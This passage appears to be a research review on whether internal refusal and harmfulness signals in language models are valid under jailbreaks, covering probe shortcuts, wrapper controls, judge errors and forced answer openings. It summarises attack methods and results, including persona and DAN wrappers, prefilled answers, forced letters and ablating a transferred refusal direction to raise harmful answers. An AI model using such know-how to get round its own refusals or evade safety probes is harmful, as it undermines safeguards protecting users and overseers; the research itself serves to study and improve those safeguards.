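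The result may still depend on token position, since Husieva and Alvarez used the same two tokens as Zhao and colleagues. The refusal-related direction also separated its groups less well and less consistently. Noise in a fitted direction lowers its cosine with any other direction, so noise could explain some of the weak alignment.

The harmfulness directions also differed between attack methods. Those from Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while those from X-Teaming were comparatively close to orthogonal to the others. A direction usually separated harmful from benign conversations best for the method it came from and transferred moderately to the rest. Researchers who want to hold harm recognition fixed while testing a refusal signal may therefore need to validate their measure of it in each family. For instance, a refusal signal could appear to separate from harm recognition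 in code only because a harmfulness direction fitted on plain requests no longer measures harm there.

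## Separating refusal from surface features of the prompt

A signal can separate refused from answered requests perfectly and still depend on how the requests look. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, demonstrates this with two scores. Let T be the attribute that a score should measure and N a nuisance, each equal to 0 or 1. One score is T, and the other is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. For a refusal signal, T could be 1 if the model refuses, and N could be 1 if the prompt is a short, direct command. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

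| Request | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, direct command | 1 | 1.5 |
| Refused, other wording | 1 | 1 |
| Answered, direct command | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answered, other wording | 0 | 0 |

T and T + 0.5N both rank every refused request above every answered one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if someone rewords a direct command and the model still refuses, T stays at 1 while T + 0.5N falls from 1.5 to 1. The AUROC of T + αN drops only when α is 1 or more, because an answered direct command then scores at least as high as a refused request that isn't phrased as a direct command.

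### Measuring dependence on a nuisance

One of Klein's two main measures of this dependence is leakage, which is how well the score predicts the nuisance when the target is fixed. Klein computes the AUROC of the score for N among inputs with the same T, takes its distance from 0.5, and averages that distance over the two values of T. In the example, the score T has a leakage of 0 and the score T + 0.5N has the maximum, 0.5.

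Leakage compares different texts, which may differ in more than the nuisance. The other measure therefore uses edits that change only the nuisance within a text:

nuisance shift = average change in the score when N flips / average gap in the score between T = 1 and T = 0.

The gap comes from a pool of texts in which T and N are unrelated. The shift is positive if the score follows the training correlation. It is 0 for a score equal to T and 0.5 for a score equal to T + 0.5N. Any edit may move a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved the scores by 1% to 6% of the gap.

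The experiments cover restaurant reviews, short biographies and Amazon reviews. In the restaurant reviews, for example, the target is the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance is their opinion of the food. Two language models checked each edit, and Klein kept only those both accepted, 41% of the restaurant edits and 93% of the biography edits.

Klein then fitted 70 linear scores per setting, using several methods and layers, on data in which target and nuisance agreed in 90% of examples. The table shows the nuisance shifts of the scores whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best score's.

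| Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen2.5-7B | Shift in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Writing in the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

A shift of 0.83 means that rewriting only the comments about food moves the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. Choosing the score with the highest AUROC does not reliably avoid this problem, because the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

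The training data cause most of the dependence. Writers use the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but the scores depended on it at least as strongly as on negation when the training sample linked it to negative sentiment. When Klein trained on data in which target and nuisance were unrelated, the average shift of the most accurate scores stayed within 0.08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it reached 0.28 in Qwen.

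A simple model explains both the main effect and the exception. Suppose an activation is Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are vectors of length 1, and T and N agree in a share ρ of the training examples. The difference in means is then

u + (2ρ − 1)v.

When ρ = 0.9, this is u + 0.8v, and the nuisance shift is 0.8 if u and v are at right angles. When ρ = 0.5, the v term is zero and the direction is u. But if u and v have a cosine of 0.7, changing N still moves the projection onto u by 0.7. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so balanced data alone could not separate them.

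Klein also tested a probe that first removes the estimated nuisance direction from the activations. When Klein chose among all the scores by how well they handled conflicting cases, such as good service with bad food, the choice was always a probe of this kind. In Qwen, the shift fell from 0.69 to 0.34 for restaurants and from 0.22 to 0.03 for biographies, while AUROC fell by less than 0.01. The method needs labels for the nuisance, which jailbreak researchers already have because they know which wrapper they used.

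### Nuisance edits for wrappers

Klein studied sentiment and occupation, not refusal, but similar edits can be made to jailbreak prompts. A researcher can keep the payload and change the wrapper, for example by moving a request from a plain sentence into a field of an online form. The placebo would be a trivial change to the form, such as renaming a field.

Suppose the signal averages 6 on refused requests and 2 on answered ones, a gap of 4. Suppose also that putting the refused requests in a form lowers their average to 4.4, although the model refuses them just as often. The nuisance shift is the drop divided by the gap, or 1.6/4 = 0.4. If renaming a field in the form moves the signal by only 0.1, or 0.025 of the gap, the drop of 1.6 is much too large to attribute to editing the prompt in general.

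The hard part is changing a prompt's format without changing how strongly the model is inclined to refuse it. A reader can check that an edited review still praises the service, but nobody can judge a model's inclination to refuse by reading the prompt. The best available check is probably to sample many answers to each payload in both formats and keep the payloads with similar refusal rates. This excludes most successful jailbreaks, because a successful wrapper changes the refusal rate. The edits are therefore most useful for failed attacks and for harmless requests that the model answers in either format.

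*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies a similar design to an internal harmfulness score. It puts 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals into plain prompts and into five families of wrappers. Harmful content raised the score by 0.521 and wrapping lowered it by 0.094. The interaction was −0.257, meaning that wrapping narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless goals. If the wrappers only shifted the measurement, both sets of scores would move by the same amount and the interaction would be zero, unless the harmless scores were already too low to fall further.

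### Harmful phrasing without the harm

*False Sense of Security* uses the reverse of nuisance edits, changing a prompt's harm while keeping its form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms with harmless words that looked or sounded similar. They tested three models, using four collections of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones. Accuracy was at least 98.6% on the original test prompts but 8% to 37% on the cleaned ones, a fall of 63 to 91 percentage points. The cleaned prompts count as harmless, so the errors on them are false alarms.

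The researchers attribute the errors to the instructional phrasing typical of harmful datasets and to trigger words. When they paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove the instructional phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. To test trigger words, they used XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts that includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these safe questions.

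Two further results support this account. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate.

The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers paraphrased only the harmless prompts. Their probes tended to classify unfamiliar text as harmless. Probes trained on one set of harmful prompts detected fewer than half of those in another, AdvBench. A probe with this tendency would do well on paraphrased harmless prompts even if its output did not depend on their content.

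The cleaning may also have introduced a problem. One example in the instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which looks like a misspelling, and a model might still associate the phrase with money laundering. Paraphrasing would remove such oddities along with the instructional phrasing, so some of the recovery may come from removing the oddities.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm, because the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly when asked directly. But this test used the ordinary datasets, on which word counting also works well. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been much more informative.

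Surface shortcuts may not explain every failure on new data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites work by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC on datasets left out of training. Fomin found sparse latents specific to particular datasets, but these latents did not account for the loss.

### Pairs matched for wording

A harm probe can do much better when harm is not correlated with wording in its training data. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built pairs of prompts by filling each handwritten template once with a harmful action and once with a harmless action of the same length. On these pairs, a probe using only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a harm probe on the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B reached 0.99.

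The pairs still differ in the words for the action, so a probe could score well by learning which actions are harmful rather than a general concept of harm. To test this, Bosco and Srinivasan left out one XSTest category at a time. The probe generalized well to most of the eight left-out categories, with an average AUROC of 0.95, but its AUROC fell to 0.78 for discrimination, the hardest category.

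How much a probe outperforms a text-only classifier also depends on the benchmark. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares harm probes with classifiers that use only the words or characters of a prompt. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On a separate set of prompts, mostly from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

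### Harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

Matching the wording of plain harmful and harmless requests does not protect a probe against jailbreak wrappers. Bosco and Srinivasan trained detectors on unwrapped prompts, both harmful ones and harmless ones that sound alarming. They then put new harmless requests into a jailbreak template and counted how many the detectors flagged. They repeated the test after adding wrapped prompts of both kinds to the training data.

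| Model and place of reading | Wrapped harmless prompts flagged, plain training | After training with wrapped prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 78% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

The detectors also flagged every wrapped harmful prompt in the models for which the paper reports a figure. Without the harmless controls, the detectors would have looked perfect, even though most of them were responding to the template.

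RWKV-6's plain detector flagged all of the wrapped harmful prompts and none of the wrapped harmless ones, so it seems to need no correction with this wrapper. But when the researchers put harmful requests into the DAN persona prompt, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. A detector that passes the test with one wrapper may therefore fail with another. The zeros in the last column may not hold for other wrappers either, because a probe can learn to ignore a template it has seen in training.

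Wrappers can also cause the opposite error. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes at the final token of the prompt recognized plain harmful requests well but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. The paper rules out a simple threshold problem because a lower threshold would produce more false alarms on XSTest. But the XSTest prompts had no wrapper, so a separate threshold for wrapped prompts could still work if the templates lower all scores by a similar amount. Testing this would require harmless prompts in the same templates.

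Researchers can build such controls at scale. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) places the harmful and harmless requests of each pair in byte-identical wrappers, so the prompts differ only in the request. This is not possible for encodings, which rewrite the request itself. The harmless counterparts also need checking. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* reports that one of its supposedly harmless counterparts still contained a harmful request and another was malformed, although removing both pairs changed the results by less than one percentage point.

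### Why the results are compatible

A direction also picks up any feature that is correlated with harm in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful requests and ordinary tasks, which differ in phrasing and vocabulary as well as harm. In the simple model, ρ is then close to 1 and the difference in means is close to u + v, which gives phrasing as much weight as harm. The cleaned prompts therefore score high, because they keep the phrasing of harmful requests without the harm. The templates of Bosco and Srinivasan lower ρ to 0.5 for sentence structure and length, so using these two features doesn't improve a probe's accuracy.

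The wrapper results need a different explanation, because no training prompt had a wrapper and the wrapper could not have been correlated with harm. But a direction can respond to something that never varied in training. Suppose a harmful payload adds (1, 0) to the activation and a wrapper adds (0.8, 0.6):

| Prompt | Activation | Projection onto (1, 0) | Projection onto (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
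| Harmless, plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, plain | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Harmless, wrapped | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Harmful, wrapped | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The difference in means computed from plain prompts is (1, 0). With a threshold of 0.5, this direction wrongly flags the wrapped harmless prompt. The direction (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to the wrapper's effect and classifies all four cases correctly with a threshold of 0.3.

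A probe trained on all four kinds of prompt can find the better direction, so training with wrapped prompts helps it. But the difference in means over the same four kinds is still (1, 0), because the wrapper adds the same amount to the harmful and the harmless average. Most refusal directions are differences in means, so balanced wrappers can leave them just as sensitive to wrappers as before.

### Transfer across model architectures

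Bosco and Srinivasan also asked whether a direction from one kind of network works in another. Llama and Mistral are transformers, which use attention to pass information between tokens. Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 instead update a running state as they process tokens, by different methods, and Zamba2 combines a Mamba network with attention.

The coordinates of two models have no natural correspondence, so the researchers ran the same prompts through both and looked for the rotation that best matches the activations:

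minimize ‖RXₛ − Xₜ‖ over all rotations R.

The columns of Xₛ and Xₜ are the source and target models' activations for the same prompts, with each coordinate rescaled. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot match two sets of activations that have different shapes.

A harm probe moved from Llama to Falcon-Mamba in this way worked almost as well as Falcon-Mamba's own. Both had an average AUROC of 0.95 across the left-out categories. On the hardest category, the moved probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the moved probe's AUROC was 0.33.

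They also transferred Llama's refusal direction to the target models, ablated it, and gave the models plain harmful requests. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

| Target | No change | Moved direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2-7B, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
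| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, about the same as removing the one from Llama. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where a random direction also had a large effect, and inconclusive for the attention output of Zamba2.

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the architectures share one representation of refusal. Their results are good evidence that the models arrange these prompts in similar ways, but they don't show what the shared direction measures. The refusal direction is the usual difference between mean activations on harmful prompts and on Alpaca tasks. Rotating that difference gives the same result as rotating the two means and then subtracting. So if the rotation matches the two models' activations well, the rotated direction must be close to the one the same contrast would give in the target model, Falcon-Mamba.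 The cosine between the two was indeed 0.998.

If the contrasted prompts differ in phrasing or topic as well as harm, the contrast includes those differences too. Both directions come from the same contrast between the same kinds of prompt, so their agreement is mainly evidence of reliability.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared ways of aligning models with each other and found that geometric fit is not a good guide to whether a probe will transfer. Closely related models may need no alignment. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those base models. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03.

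### What carries over to refusal directions

The cleaned prompts and the matched pairs both test harm probes, but the lesson about training contrasts applies at least as strongly to refusal directions, because researchers usually fit these on the same kinds of data. Such directions must measure more than wording, though, because one direction still separated harmful from harmless requests on the closely matched English prompts of Ifebi and colleagues.

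The false-alarm rates for harm do not carry over to refusal, because a feature that is irrelevant to whether a request is harmful may still affect whether the model refuses it. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, a high harm score is an error but a high refusal signal is correct. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and trigger words independently in prompts to small chat models. Refusals depended mainly on harm, but trigger words also made the models refuse some harmless requests. A refusal signal that ignored trigger words completely would therefore be slightly wrong for these models.

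Harm and refusal still vary together in matched pairs, so separating them requires the crossed design with matched wording. Matching may also produce directions with almost no effect on refusal, as *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) found in one model using topic-matched prompts.

Bosco and Srinivasan measured how a strong persona wrapper shifts the activations of harmful prompts. In the residual stream, the cosine between this shift and the refusal direction was 0.76 in Mistral-7B and 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the wrapper raised the refusal signal in both models. But the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Mistral and 1% of the time on Llama. The increase therefore can't reflect a stronger inclination to refuse in Mistral, and it probably comes from the wrapper's text, which shares features with harmful requests.

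The result also depends on where the researchers read the signal. At the output of the attention layers, before the model adds it to the residual stream, the cosines were −0.02 in Mistral and 0.17 in Llama. A refusal direction fitted there would hardly respond to this wrapper on average, which removes most of the spurious increase. But a valid refusal signal should have fallen in Mistral, where the wrapper stopped most refusals.

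## Whether the signal predicts the model's answer

A refusal signal should be higher before refusals than before other answers. To check this, researchers need to label every answer, usually with an automated judge. If the judge makes different mistakes in different jailbreak families, a valid signal will seem to work in some families and fail in others.

### Not refusing and actually helping

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker. A refusal classifier is a model trained to recognize refusals in any wording. A judge of harmful success counts an answer as a success only if it also helps with the harmful request. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of scoring instructions for such judges, gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

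Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far these judges can disagree. They ran eight attacks on three small models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with a phrase search, a classifier that gives each answer a risk score, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table shows average success rates for five of the attacks.

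| Attack | No refusal phrase | Risk classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Optimized suffix | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation is the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the least successful under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. In those cases the model neither refused nor helped, so a low refusal signal would be correct even though the attack failed.

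The number of attempts also affects these rates. The translation attack used four languages, and the phrase search counted a request as a success if any of the four answers lacked a refusal phrase. If a judge mistakes 10% of refusals for successes and its errors are independent, it will report a success for 34% of the requests that the model refused all four times (1 − 0.9⁴).

The StrongREJECT column is not ground truth either, because nobody has validated this judge on these answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times. The phrase search counted at least one success for all 50 requests, and the StrongREJECT judge did so for half of them. One researcher read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%, so the StrongREJECT judge was at least much closer.

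### How often judges are wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges of harmful jailbreak success against human labels. On 400 answers that included refusals, the best judge was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a judge using the StrongREJECT instructions. Both also did well on a second dataset, but all the answers were in English, so the results provide little evidence about translation attacks.

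The second dataset contains 330 answers without explicit refusals, of which people labelled 73 as successes. The judge from the standard benchmark JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on these answers, but labelling every answer a failure would have been 77.9% accurate. Mu's figures imply that the judge labelled about 85 answers as successes, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. The success rate from its labels, 26%, is still close to the 22% from the human labels because the two kinds of error largely cancel. But both kinds matter when a researcher uses the judge's labels to test whether a signal predicts individual answers.

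Refusal classifiers have similar problems, and jailbreaks make them worse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* uses the WildGuard classifier and checks it against labels from two of the paper's authors. Its accuracy was 84% on each of the two jailbreak collections and 91% to 94% on five collections of other prompts. In a further check on jailbreaks alone, WildGuard counted 55% of answers as non-refusals, while people counted 30%. It missed very few real non-refusals, but people confirmed only about half of the answers it labeled as non-refusals.

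The two people who labeled the answers did not fully agree on what counts as a refusal. Across 1,200 answers, one used the label "non-harmful compliance" 322 times and the other 114 times. When they split between that label and "refusal", the same person nearly always chose "refusal". Jailbreaks probably make the distinction harder, because a model can stay in character or keep the requested format and still leave out the harmful content.

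### What judge error does to a valid signal

Suppose a signal is 6 before every refusal and 2 before every other answer, so it predicts refusal perfectly. In each of three families, the model refuses 60 of 100 prompts and gives harmful help on the other 40. The families differ only in the judge's mistakes, which are related to the signal only through the true outcome.

| Family | Judge's mistakes | Reported success rate | Average signal of reported successes | AUROC against the judge's labels |
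|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | None | 40% | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Translation | Counts 30 refusals as successes | 70% | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| Code | Counts 20 harmful answers as refusals | 20% | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Of the 70 reported successes in the translation row, 40 have a signal of 2 and 30 have a signal of 6. A researcher who trusts these labels would conclude that the signal measures refusal well only under personas, and that translation attacks often succeed while the refusal signal is high. Chua and colleagues found this kind of pattern for PAIR. Mislabelled refusals are one possible explanation, since Nguyen and colleagues found that PAIR's success rate was 91% with one judge and 21% with another.

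Judge error can also make a poor signal look good. For example, a direction in a late layer may reflect only whether the model is about to write "I cannot". It would agree very well with a judge that searches for that phrase, but the agreement would not show that either measures refusal in general.

Labelling a sample of answers by hand in every family would reveal both problems. The labels also have to match the claim, which for a refusal signal means separating refusals from other coherent answers, harmful or not. If researchers label attack success instead, every evasive or mistaken answer counts as a failed attack, and a low signal on those answers looks like an error.

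### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates have to estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they have to estimate them accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Comparing the best of four translations with a single answer to a suffix attack fails it for the same reason.

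The second condition concerns how closely the judge follows the standard it is meant to apply. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an ideal judge that applies the intended definition of success without error, such as an expert deciding whether an answer breaks a company's policy. Conclusions about safety are about success as this ideal judge would score it, so a difference in success rates between two attacks means little if the real judge departs from the ideal more for one attack than for the other.

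A jailbreak success rate of 30% may mean that the model always helps with 30 of 100 prompts, or that it helps with each prompt 30% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling, average success on 100 prompts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. A refusal signal read at the end of the prompt has the same value no matter how many answers researchers sample, so it is best to compare it with the share of answers that are refusals rather than with a single answer or the best of several.

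### Forced answer openings

Kwon studied the most direct way of forcing an opening, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. When those words were a short affirmative phrase, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 3% of harmful requests instead of 100%. Kwon found harmful content in 45 of the 48 non-refusals in a sample.

The forced words in this attack come after the prompt, so a signal read at the end of the prompt is identical with and without them. If the signal correctly predicts refusal without the forced words, it will predict refusal with them too, and will be wrong when the attack succeeds. The signal may still be a good measure of the model's inclination at the end of the prompt, but that inclination does not by itself determine what the model will write.

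Reading the signal later, at the start of the answer, creates a different problem because the value can depend partly on the words at that position. Kwon projected the activations there onto the direction of a harm probe, which is not a refusal direction. The average projection was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it. But it fell even lower with harmless openings, to −0.82 for one that introduced a fun fact and −0.11 for one that introduced a poem. Kwon treats the measurement only as an illustration.

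The model also refused at most 7% of the time after the harmless openings, so the low readings there are at least partly right. But none of its answers after the poem opening contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the attack. The projection would therefore be a poor guide to whether an attack produces harmful instructions, even if it tracked refusal. Researchers could separate the effect of the request from that of the forced words by comparing harmful and harmless requests after the same opening, where the token is identical.

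Reading the signal only at the first token could also miss part of what determines the answer, because the continuation seems to depend on several early tokens. Kwon tried to bring refusals back by adding the harm direction at different points in the answer. When Kwon added it over the first half of a short window, covering the forced words and about seven tokens after them, the model refused 42% of the requests, about as many as when Kwon added it over the whole window. Adding it at the first position alone gave 9%, and adding it over the second half gave 6%, even at double strength.

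### Forced letters

Multiple-choice tests impose a different constraint by requiring the model to answer with a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models received each question in its original form, with four options, and again as an open question. They almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused in open form.

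The signal also changed. The researchers fitted a refusal direction on refused and answered prompts from another dataset, then measured the cosine between that direction and each activation. For Llama, they used layer 11 and the token that closes the user's message, five tokens from the end of the prompt.

| Prompts | Average cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |
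| Open questions that Llama mostly refused | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |

On average, the signal and the refusals fell together, as expected if the signal is valid. In the open format, the signal also differed between questions, with higher average cosines for those Llama refused more often. These differences disappeared in the multiple-choice format. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines differed in the same order but were all close to zero, and few refused questions were available, so the evidence comes almost entirely from Llama.

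The table also shows a failure that the researchers do not discuss. On average, the open questions that Llama mostly refused score much closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones. If we set the threshold halfway between the two reference groups, at about 0.185, these averages would lead us to predict that Llama answers the questions it usually refuses. The signal can rank questions within this benchmark, but it may need a different threshold here than for the reference prompts.

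It is also unclear which part of the multiple-choice format lowers the cosine. A separate test added instructions to the multiple-choice prompts one part at a time. Nearly all of Llama's refusals open with the word "I". On questions that Llama mostly refused, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 without an instruction to reply with only a letter, and about 0.05 with it. A sentence saying that the question was multiple choice had much less effect. This is good evidence that the instruction suppresses refusal, but the test measured word probabilities, not cosines. The drop in the cosine could come partly from the list of options, and measuring the cosine on harmless questions in both formats would show how much.

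The researchers also labeled refusals differently in the two formats. For open questions, they searched the answers for refusal phrases. For multiple choice, they counted a refusal whenever the most likely next token was not one of the four letters. Picking a letter therefore doesn't count as a refusal, although a single letter helps a user much less than an explanation would.

### Group averages and single prompts

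Results like these compare averages, and a signal's average can differ between groups even if the signal doesn't predict the model's answers within each group. Suppose 100 plain requests all have a signal of 6 and the model refuses every one, while 100 persona prompts all have a signal of 2 and the model answers 80. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher signal than a randomly chosen answered one, is then 0.92, counting ties as half. But all the persona prompts have the same signal, so among them it predicts refusal no better than chance.

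Average shifts in the refusal signal also do not reliably predict success rates across attacks or models. Bosco and Srinivasan's persona wrapper raised the signal in both Mistral and Llama but worked well only on Mistral. Ball and colleagues built one of their jailbreak vectors from an attack that usually failed, yet that vector stopped other attacks.

Prediction within a single attack avoids these problems because the wrapper is the same for every prompt. Kwon weakened the forced opening until the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm-probe score then predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.63 in one layer and 0.72 in the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusals no better than chance. Under the original attack, the model answered nearly every request, which left almost no variation to predict.

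A refusal direction fitted on those same two groups did about as well as the harm direction, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64 respectively. No single direction at any layer, or at any of the first four positions in the answer, exceeded 0.73, while a probe that used the whole activation reached about 0.85. With 70 prompts, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the refusal direction's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The probe's advantage is more reliable and suggests that a single projection can discard much of the information in the activations about the upcoming answer.

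### Identically trained models

Even within one attack, prompts differ in wording, and a signal could predict refusals by tracking the wording alone. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reduces this problem by comparing two models on the same prompt. The researchers gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models that had been pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

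Two models built on the same pretraining run failed to refuse almost the same prompts. After correction for sampling noise, their non-refusal rates on individual prompts had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 when the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. A valid refusal signal should help explain this drop.

Within a single model, the signal did predict which prompts were refused more often. In all twelve models that the researchers examined first, prompts with higher projections had more refusals, and the corrected correlations between projection and non-refusal rate ranged from −0.55 to −0.78. Some of this relationship may come from the prompts' wording, or from templates that work well against every model.

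The comparison between models is stricter. Suppose that on one prompt, model A has a projection of 5 and answers 20% of the time, while model B has a projection of 3 and answers 60% of the time. The difference in projections is 2 and the difference in answer rates is −40 percentage points, as we would expect if the projection measures refusal. The researchers computed both differences for every prompt, correlated them and reversed the sign, so a positive result means the model with the higher projection tends to refuse more. Anything that affects both models equally cancels out, including judging errors that are equally common in both models' answers.

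The result depends heavily on where the signal is read. Most of the figures below come from 72 pairs of models covering 24 sets of pretraining data.

| What the researchers read | Correlation between the two differences |
|---|---|
| Refusal direction, layer 13 of 16, last token of the prompt | 0.575 |
| Refusal direction, layer 11, second-to-last token | 0.306 |
| Refusal direction, any layer, third-to-last to seventh-to-last token | At most 0.23 |
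| Early estimate of the answer's opening words, layer 13, last token | 0.349 |
| Harmfulness direction, last token of the request | At most 0.14 in size |

At the best of these places, the projection accounts for about a third of the variance in the differences (0.575²), and at layer 11 for about 9%. The researchers found layer 13 by searching the first twelve models and recorded their prediction before testing it on the others, so it is not just a lucky pick from many. The correlation was somewhat lower, at 0.49, in smaller models with 300 million parameters, and the researchers tested no models larger than 1 billion parameters.

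The signal at layer 13 also contains information beyond an early estimate of the answer's first word. When the researchers held constant the estimate of the opening words from the same layer and token, the correlation fell only from 0.575 to 0.528. The harmfulness result is weak evidence about harm recognition, because that reading mostly reflected which token ended the request. A better measure of harmfulness might still predict the answer well.

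The usual procedure for choosing a refusal direction could not have selected layer 13, because it excludes the last fifth of the network. When the researchers used that procedure to choose a separate layer and token for each of the twelve models, the correlation was only 0.10. They note that the low correlation may come from reading the two models in a pair at different tokens. Still, the layers and tokens that suit ablation were clearly poor at explaining which model would refuse which prompt.

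They also tested whether the projection affects the answers. On every prompt, they changed one model's projection at layer 13 to match the value in a model from another pretraining run, adjusting for the two models' different scales. They measured the effect as

(correlation after the change − correlation before) / (correlation between models from the same run − correlation before).

On average over 12 combinations of models, the change closed about half (0.492) of the gap in correlation between models from different runs and models from the same run. With rounded values, if the change raises the correlation from 0.82 to 0.90, and models from the same run correlate at 0.984, it closes 0.08/0.164, or about 0.49, of the gap. When the researchers assigned the other model's values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike. The same change at layer 11 and the second-to-last token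 had almost no average effect.

This experiment shows most clearly what we gain by predicting the model's answer to each prompt. The change altered which prompts the model refused but moved the average non-refusal rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, so a comparison of averages would have found almost nothing. Ordinary steering, which adds the same amount on every prompt, mostly changes the average instead. In one of these models, it lowered the non-refusal rate from 74% at the most negative amount to 21% at the most positive.

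The correlations pool all 3,212 prompts, which span many kinds of jailbreak. They show that the signal can predict refusal across a varied collection, but not whether it does so equally well under personas, code and translation. The researchers separated the effects of template and request on 1,212 prompts that combine 300 requests with 91 templates. For each model, they estimated how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse, then subtracted both from the non-refusal rates. Applying the same subtraction to the projections would show whether the signal predicts the part of non-refusal that depends on the specific pairing of request and template.

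These results support reading the signal at the last token of the prompt, in a fairly late layer, at least in small models of this design. The tokens just before it carried much less information about which model would refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues read Llama's signal four tokens before the last one, so their cosines describe averages for groups of questions and may predict individual refusals poorly. The intervention at layer 13 also covered every token of the answer as the model generated it, so its effect does not come from the last prompt token alone. When the opening of the answer is forced, even a perfect reading at the last prompt token comes too early to predict the answer.
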